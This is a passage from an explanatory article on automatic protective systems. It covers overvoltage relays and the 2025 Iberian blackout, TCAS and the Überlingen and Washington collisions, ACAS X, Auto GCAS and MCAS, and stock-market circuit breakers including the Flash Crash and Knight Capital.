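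Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some *shunt reactors*, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. All three steps tended to raise the voltage. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was still within limits, below 420 kilovolts on the main 400-kilovolt network, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The rest took about 90 seconds:

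| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units lose 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces lose 928 MW |
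| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when the plants cut output by 500 megawatts, they also stopped absorbing about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr of absorption.

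Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage, because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less load. The higher voltage then tripped other plants. In the model that Albustami and Taha use, the cascade continues as long as each trip raises the voltage at some other relay by more than that relay's remaining margin. The three large steps removed 2,010 megawatts, only about 8% of the demand that Spain eventually lost.

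The relays on the lines to France worked as intended. They disconnected Iberia once it had fallen out of step, which kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe.

### Which trips came too early

Generators have overvoltage relays because high voltage can destroy their equipment. Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. Many of the disconnections after 12:33:18, when the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply, followed settings that the rules allowed. But Bialek notes that the transmission voltage stayed below 435 kilovolts until then, by which time the three large steps had already happened. Modern Power Systems reports one reading of 435.4 kilovolts near Badajoz, though the loss of the plants may have affected it.

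At least ten trips broke the applicable requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Some relays had setpoints below the required level. Others tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, and they measured voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid.

Where a relay measures voltage can matter as much as its setpoint. At Granada, the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well within limits, when the transformer tripped. Albustami and Taha point out that a transformer's ratio stays fixed over a few seconds, so the voltage on its other side can be too high while the main grid looks normal. Suppose a transformer between the 400- and 220-kilovolt networks has a ratio of 1.70, chosen earlier when the main grid's voltage was lower. Ignoring losses, 417.9 kilovolts on one side becomes 246 on the other, above Spain's upper limit of 245. A relay on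 the 220-kilovolt side would correctly trip to protect its equipment, while operators would see nothing unusual on the main grid.

We will probably never know how many trips were early and how many were proper. The panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the third large step. Many rooftop solar systems also disconnected when the voltage rose, and grid operators could not see or control them.

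EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, lists frequent disconnections by overvoltage protection among Spain's persistent problems before the blackout. Each disconnection was a warning and a chance to find a wrong setting, as the first breaker failure at Salem was for the reactor's maintenance staff.

### Why the defence plans did not stop it

Load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it responded to falling frequency when the underlying problem was high voltage. The high voltage had caused generators to disconnect, which made the frequency fall. Cutting off customers raised the voltage further because it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and reduced the load on the lines. It may also have disconnected solar panels along with the households around them. Even so, Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.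 The panel's simulations also show that more *inertia*, the stored energy of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and Spain had some that was not in use. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

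So Spain had too little automation in one place and badly set automation in another. Switching in a shunt reactor is easy to automate because operators can reverse it and it disconnects nobody. Disconnecting a power station is much harder to undo, yet relays did that within seconds, while a person had to switch in the shunt reactors.

Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no penalty for it. Portugal requires its larger renewable plants to help control voltage, and no generators tripped there until the Spanish cascade reached it.

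In its own account, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) instead blamed an accumulation of circumstances that far exceeded the N-1 criterion. They did far exceed it, but the rising voltage was a common cause of several of them, and N-1 planning covers one loss at a time. Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026, and Bialek had reported no results by August.

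The problem also occurred outside Spain. In a separate investigation, ENTSO-E (2026) found that on 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian collapse, North Macedonia's grid was running above its 420-kilovolt limit when all the transformers between its 400- and 110-kilovolt networks tripped, blacking out the country.

### What the panel recommends

Most of the panel's 21 recommendations concern voltage. The panel recommends that generators, including wind and solar plants, adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, and that shunt reactors switch automatically. It also recommends that Spain keep its 400-kilovolt network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, as most of Europe does, which would restore a margin below the level at which plants disconnect.

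The panel wants grid operators to check that each plant's relay settings match what the system needs, and to investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation. It also wants small solar systems to be able to stay connected through short periods of high voltage, defence plans to respond to fast voltage changes, and load shedding to avoid disconnecting areas that are feeding power into the grid.

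Carrying this out requires information that operators often lack. Albustami and Taha propose software that calculates, for each possible event, whether the voltage at any plant would reach the relay's setpoint before other equipment could respond. If so, it looks for the cheapest fast correction. In a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip. When it lacks a plant's relay settings, it marks the plant's safety as unknown. They have tested it only in simulation so far, and using it on a real grid would require the settings of thousands of privately owned relays.

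The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel's remit does not include checking whether anyone follows them. Spain has begun by addressing the largest gap. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica started authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

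## Aircraft: collision avoidance, ground avoidance and MCAS

Operators can shut down a reactor or disconnect a power line, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Its protective systems change the flight path, so the new path must also be safe. On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells the pilots to climb or descend. On some fighter jets, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls for a few seconds. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS pushed the nose down without the pilots' approval, and at first they did not know it existed.

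### How TCAS measures danger in seconds

TCAS is a last defence for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, altitude and rough direction from the replies. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The US Congress made TCAS compulsory for airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and US airlines had until the end of 1993 to install it.

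The main setpoint of TCAS is a time called *tau*, which approximates the number of seconds until two aircraft are closest. According to a booklet on the system from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS calculates tau by dividing the distance between the aircraft by the speed at which they are closing. Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 12 / 900 of an hour, or 48 seconds.

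As tau falls, TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If tau keeps falling, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". The setpoints depend on the aircraft's height:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical gap sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | none | none |
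| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 700 |

Longer warning times protect more airspace but cause more unnecessary alerts, so TCAS uses shorter times at low altitude, where traffic is dense. It also checks vertical separation, so an aircraft passing well above or below does not trigger an alert.

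Tau alone would miss some dangers. If one aircraft drifts towards another at 20 knots from half a mile away, tau is 90 seconds, although a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also has a minimum distance, inside which it can issue an advisory even if tau is still high. For a resolution advisory at cruising height, this distance is 1.1 nautical miles.

### Five seconds to respond

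To choose a manoeuvre, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and compares a climb with a descent. It normally selects the one that gives more vertical distance. If that one would cross the other aircraft's altitude, it selects the other, provided this still achieves the gap in the table. It then picks the mildest version that works, which may be only an instruction to stop climbing.

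The calculation assumes that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerates gently, at a quarter of a *g*, to 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 35 seconds' notice, a pilot in level flight who does this gains about 710 feet. One who takes ten seconds to start gains about 585, slightly less than TCAS's 600-foot target at cruising height, and one who spends 15 seconds discussing it gains only about 460. This leaves time for a rehearsed movement but little for discussing whether to make it. If TCAS has to strengthen or reverse its instruction, it allows the pilot two and a half seconds to respond.

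When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units must select opposite directions. The first to declare a threat selects a direction and sends the other a message every second that rules out the same direction. If the first selects a climb, the other may only select a descent or a limit on climbing. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment, and the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number then reverses its selection.

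The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened. Both results depend on pilots doing roughly what the calculation assumes.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working at two screens and on two radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to him.

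BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report by Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start descending |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
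| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. "He is guiding us down," the instructor in command replied, meaning the controller. The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from steepening. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

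TCAS gave the two crews opposite instructions, as designed, and the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but according to the BFU it would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. The crews had no common rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller, and the Tupolev's crew could not see the instruction TCAS had given the Boeing.

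The rulebooks were partly to blame. The Tupolev's operations manual called correctly following controllers' instructions one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

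In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to obey a resolution advisory whatever a controller says, unless obeying is too dangerous. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an article on a pilot's own website, says that ICAO now agrees. The FAA also tells American crews to follow the advisory over the controller, and tells controllers not to contradict a crew that reports one. A crew may still refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight or if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight, but they then take over responsibility for staying clear.

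Engineers also changed the TCAS software. Version 7.0 could reverse an instruction if the situation changed, but it worked badly when both aircraft were descending close together because one crew had obeyed and the other had not. Version 7.1 detects this case and can reverse the obedient crew's instruction. It also replaced the spoken phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which had led some pilots to increase their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, with "level off, level off". RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published the new version in June 2008, six years after the collision, and the FAA expected units to be in service by 2010 or 2011.

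These changes gave the machine's instruction priority over a human controller's. The machine gained no further control of the aircraft, because it could still only recommend a climb, a descent or a limit on either, and a pilot had to carry out the recommendation.

### Why TCAS gives no instructions near the ground

TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, because aircraft near an airport routinely pass close to one another and a needless order to climb would break off a landing. Advisories to descend stop at a slightly greater height, because descending close to the ground is dangerous. Caleb Wagner of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), gives the exact limits for all resolution advisories as 1,100 feet when climbing and 900 feet when descending, and describes them as a trade-off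 to reduce nuisance alerts.

On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter about 278 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, which is the warning time set for that height. It gave no avoidance instruction because the airliner was below the minimum height for one. Wagner concluded that TCAS "worked as designed".

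The crew could do little in response to the traffic advisory. NTSB's *Human Performance Operations Presentation* (2026) notes that FAA guidance, which the airline had adopted, prohibits pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. They are supposed to look for the other aircraft, and people are poor at that. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), which cites a model of pilots' eyesight. In that model, when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance of detection reaches 85% only 12 seconds before they meet. Over Washington, the airliner's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. The helicopter's crew had twice told the controller that they had the airliner in sight, but they did not see that they were about to collide.

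The controller's radar system also issued a conflict alert, and about six seconds later he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. Controllers at that tower heard such alerts often. The board cites research estimating that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, which may dull controllers' reactions to the rest. The designers of TCAS switched off its instructions at low altitude to avoid the same effect in the cockpit.

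Newer equipment may allow a lower altitude limit for resolution advisories. Wagner reports a simulation in which ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the successor to TCAS, warned the crew eight seconds earlier than TCAS. When the simulation also allowed resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. An airliner on a normal approach loses roughly 10 feet a second, so the airliner in the Washington collision would still have been above 400 feet 15 seconds before impact. A version for helicopters, still in development, cut the risk by more than half with no change to the airliner's TCAS.

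These results cover missed trips, and Wagner gave no matching figure for false ones, which could be numerous on that route. Homendy's analysis counted 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,000 feet of each other near the airport, 348 of them within 500 feet. Instructions on those occasions might have led pilots to abandon many landings that would have ended safely. The NTSB recommended lowering the limits. The ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, would only have the FAA evaluate whether that is feasible, and the NTSB objected that this does not fully implement its recommendation.

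The 4,067 close encounters were also evidence that the route was dangerous, but nobody acted on them in time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, its failure to review such routes and act on the data, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

### ACAS X and the computed table

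Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and revised them after evaluations and accidents. For ACAS X, a team that included researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used a computer to generate the rules.

They described each encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the seconds left until the two are horizontally close, and the advice already given. They estimated how these quantities tend to change from one second to the next, with and without a manoeuvre. Then they assigned costs, with a very large one for a collision and smaller ones for issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. For every combination *s* and every possible piece of advice *a*, the computer calculates:

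Q(*s*, *a*) = cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min Q(*s′*, *a′*)

Here P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the encounter will be in state *s′* a second later, and the last term is the cost of the best advice available then. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach, when the aircraft either have or have not collided, then works backwards and stores the results in a large table. In flight, the unit estimates the current state, looks up the costs and selects the lowest-cost advice, which is often to issue no alert.

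Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1, an order to climb carries a penalty of 0.01, and a climb ordered now leaves a 0.1% risk of collision. The expected penalty of ordering it now is 0.011. If the unit waits five seconds, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will level off and no order will be needed. In the other 10% of cases the unit has to order a steeper climb, which carries a penalty of 0.02 and leaves a 1% risk of collision, for an expected penalty of 0.03. The expected penalty of waiting is therefore 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, so the unit gives no order yet. If the other aircraft levelled off only half the time, the expected penalty of waiting would be 0.015, and the unit would order the climb at once. The table accounts for the option of waiting and deciding again, which a fixed setpoint can only approximate.

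ACAS X still counts as fixed in advance. Its developers run the optimisation on the ground, before certification, and freeze the resulting table. Every unit with the same version uses the same table, which does not change in flight. Engineers can therefore test the exact table that will fly in millions of simulated encounters. If they dislike the results, they can adjust the penalties used in the optimisation, recompute the table and test again. The FAA has approved the standards for the airliner version.

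However, people now choose the penalties for undesirable outcomes and the model of how aircraft move, rather than each setpoint. A mistake in either can produce bad advice that nobody wrote down. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out mathematically when advice is safe and found cases where the advice from a development version of ACAS X conflicted with their results. Such a comparison is possible because the table doesn't change while people examine it. If the unit kept learning in flight, a test would show only how it behaved at the time of the test.

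### Auto GCAS: taking the controls at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose their sense of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or black out in a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An unconscious pilot can't follow an instruction, so Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) similarly distinguishes ground avoidance that commands a manoeuvre from TCAS, which recommends one.

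Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position by satellite navigation and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It also predicts the path of a recovery, which is always a roll until the wings are level followed by a pull-up at 5 *g*. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system must start the recovery when the predicted recovery path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain, and must stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it. The recovery therefore starts at the last moment when it can still work. Engineers use the term run-time assurance for the general design, in which a simple checker overrides a complicated controller only when it has to.

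A simplified calculation shows how late that moment is. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height every second. A 5 *g* pull leaves about 4 *g* to bend the path, giving a curve with a radius of 250² / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres. Levelling out then uses 1,590 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 metres of height. If the roll takes a second, the aircraft needs about 640 metres in total, and at its current rate of descent it would hit the ground in 3.6 seconds. A pilot who needed 1.5 seconds to react to a warning would have to receive it about 265 metres higher. The later trigger matters to fighter pilots because they train at low level, where a system with wide margins would keep interrupting them.

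The designers ranked three requirements. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives them in order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, and act only when a ground collision is otherwise coming.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

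Preventing collisions ranks last among the collision-avoidance system's priorities because the designers would accept some missed activations to avoid false ones. An unexpected 5 *g* climb in close formation could cause a collision, and pilots who distrusted the system would use the override. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that pilots liked Auto GCAS partly because it flies the recovery they were trained to fly.

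In one rescue, a student in an F-16 blacked out in a turn of more than 8 *g*, and his aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, called "Two recover" and got no response. Airman Magazine reports that the student had less than four seconds to live when Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled up. According to Lockheed Martin's account of a video of such a save, the student came round during the recovery and added to the pull himself. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

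Auto GCAS was fully working in the early 1990s, but the F-16 fleet did not begin to receive it until 2014. The Air Force had halted the programme because of a flawed analysis of crash data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis counted crashes without accounting for the hours flown. Once he included flight hours, the main causes of death in fighter and attack aircraft were slow reactions and incapacity. Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

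Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that shared the work, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither source dates its count. Both organisations have an interest in a high number, but a save is easy to verify because the aircraft records the recovery on its display video.

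More aircraft are getting the system. The F-35 received it in 2019. The US Navy is about to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will soon have it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force has also developed a version that avoids other aircraft, and one that avoids both aircraft and the ground. The ground system still has one manoeuvre, which ends as soon as the danger has passed.

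### How MCAS gained authority

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, MCAS, acted much more slowly than Auto GCAS, and its purpose seemed modest. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose points steeply upward, the engine housings produce extra lift that pushes it up further, and the pilot's control column becomes lighter. Certification rules require the column to become heavier, so that it warns the pilot of an approaching stall. MCAS was meant to correct the column's feel by turning the horizontal tailplane to lower the nose. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a set value.

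The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes how the design changed. The first version of MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the *g*-force were high, as in a tight turn at high speed, and could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the control column also became too light at low speed. A slow turn towards a stall involves little *g*-force, so Boeing removed the *g*-force condition. The tail also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. At 0.27 degrees a second, one activation could now last up to 9.3 seconds instead of 2.2.

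The change also removed a check. Originally, two different kinds of measurement had to agree before MCAS acted, as in a two-out-of-two vote in a reactor. Afterwards, MCAS relied on angle of attack alone, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. With the failure rates assumed in the reactor table, going from two-out-of-two to one-out-of-one makes false trips a hundred times as common.

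The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the reading was still high. A broken sensor can read high for the rest of a flight. Two uncorrected activations could move the tailplane close to its nose-down limit.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it within about three seconds. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that this assumption was wrong. The NTSB found the same year that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tailplane movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. In a 2012 simulator session described by the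 House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The Indonesian investigation found that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The previous day's crew had faced the same fault, switched off the tailplane's electric motor and landed safely, but their report did not make the problem clear. On the fatal flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short.

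Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after takeoff its left sensor read about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS, and the crew followed its advice to switch off the electric motor that moved the tailplane. But the aircraft was flying so fast, with the engines still at takeoff power, that they could not turn the tailplane back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and attributed the bad reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the dive, but thought that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the report should have covered the crew's actions more fully.

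The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The assessment had not kept up with the growth in MCAS's authority. Each expansion had a technical reason, but together they turned a small correction for rare manoeuvres into a powerful one that a single broken part could trigger repeatedly.

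The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates once for each high reading, and it can never move the tailplane so far that the pilot can't counteract it by pulling on the column. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but that isn't necessary here because the aircraft can land safely with MCAS off.

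Under the decision rule for protective devices, MCAS should always have required strong evidence before acting. A missed activation would have left a pilot with a light control column in an unusual manoeuvre, while repeated false activations could crash the aircraft. For Auto GCAS the consequences are nearly reversed, since a missed activation means hitting the ground, yet its designers still put "do no harm" first.

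## Stock exchanges: automatic trading halts

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a stock exchange can stop, and an automatic trading halt stops it when prices have moved too far or too fast. A scram ends a reactor's chain reaction, but a trading halt leaves the bad news, the debts and the unsold shares as they were. It only gives people time to find out what has happened and decide what they are willing to pay.

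### Market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones average of large American companies fell almost 23%, still the largest one-day fall on record according to *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* (Burrows, 2020). A presidential task force recommended market-wide trading halts, called *circuit breakers*, partly because a pause lets brokers and clearing houses check who can still pay. The exchanges introduced them the next year.

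The setpoints are now percentages of the previous day's close of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an American government guide for investors, gives the three levels. The last column shows where each would fall after a close of 6,000:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Index level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues | 5,580 |
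| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues | 5,220 |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | 4,800 |

The first two levels can each stop trading only once a day. After a halt at 7%, the index has to fall another six percentage points before trading halts again.

Earlier setpoints were fixed numbers of Dow points, so they became smaller percentages as the market rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points, only about 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, prices fell to the second setpoint of 550 points in about 25 minutes, and the market closed early. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, approved setpoints of 10%, 20% and 30%. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading* reported a concern that the old ones "might spark panic selling rather than stemming it".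 The setpoints were lowered to their present levels after the Flash Crash of 2010, which the 1998 setpoints had failed to stop.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about Greek debt were already pushing share prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

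High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. After about nine minutes they began selling them aggressively, then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program selling 9% of the volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer has appeared.

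By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Longer-term investors as a group had sold about 80,000, 13 times the usual amount for that period, and bought about 50,000, 10 times the usual amount. In the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, waiting buy orders had dropped to a quarter of their morning level.

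At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger the next. The exchange's software pauses the market when a chain of these orders would carry the price outside a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them (IFM, 2011). The pause coincided with the E-mini's lowest price of the day. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price rose, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

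The five-second pause applied only to the futures. Many firms' systems for trading individual shares had shut themselves off because prices were moving so strangely. This left some shares with only placeholder bids of a cent or so, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The Dow lost nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Its low was about 9% below the previous close, just short of the 10% fall that would have halted trading across the whole market.

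The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset, in a passage of their report reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). Five seconds is enough time for an algorithm to reset but hardly enough for a person to reassess a strategy. The pause probably helped by letting buy orders collect while the computers had no new trades to react to.

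*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares every E-mini transaction that day with those of the previous three days. The fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. In a summary for LSE, the researchers write that these firms, unlike traditional market makers, buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall. They call for mechanisms to stop such crashes, but their comparison does not measure the effect of the pause.

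The pause may have helped the price recover, since the seller was still selling when the price turned. But the software pauses trading only when buyers have almost disappeared, and a price that has fallen so far so fast may be about to rebound anyway. With only one event and nothing to compare it with, it is hard to say how much of the recovery the pause caused.

### Price bands for single stocks

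In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A halt began only after a bad trade had gone through, and a single mistaken trade could trigger one. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which its *Investor Bulletin* describes as a way to prevent such trades.

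Computers average a stock's price over the preceding five minutes and set a band around that average, 5% either side for most large companies during most of the day. If the average is $100, exchanges will not trade the stock below $95 or above $105. Trading continues within the band, and pauses for five minutes only if quotes stay stuck at its edge for 15 seconds.

Because the band follows the average, it limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far. Nvidia lost about 14% on 20 November 2026, according to *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge into correction* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A stock can lose that much in a day without a pause if it falls gradually.

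On 24 August 2015 the bands added to the disruption in the market. American shares opened sharply lower after falls in China, and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Because many of the holdings were paused or had not yet opened, traders could not work out that value or safely make the trade. Some funds fell by more than 30%, far more than the shares they held, and this caused more pauses. As with relays on a power grid, each device followed its own rule, and their combined effect caused the harm. The exchanges later changed how paused stocks reopen.

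### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Exchange halts respond to prices, so they do little to stop a firm that is making bad trades in many stocks at once. Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how the loss happened.

Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an abandoned function, and the missed server still had that function. The function was supposed to stop once a customer's order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop. From the opening bell, the function kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

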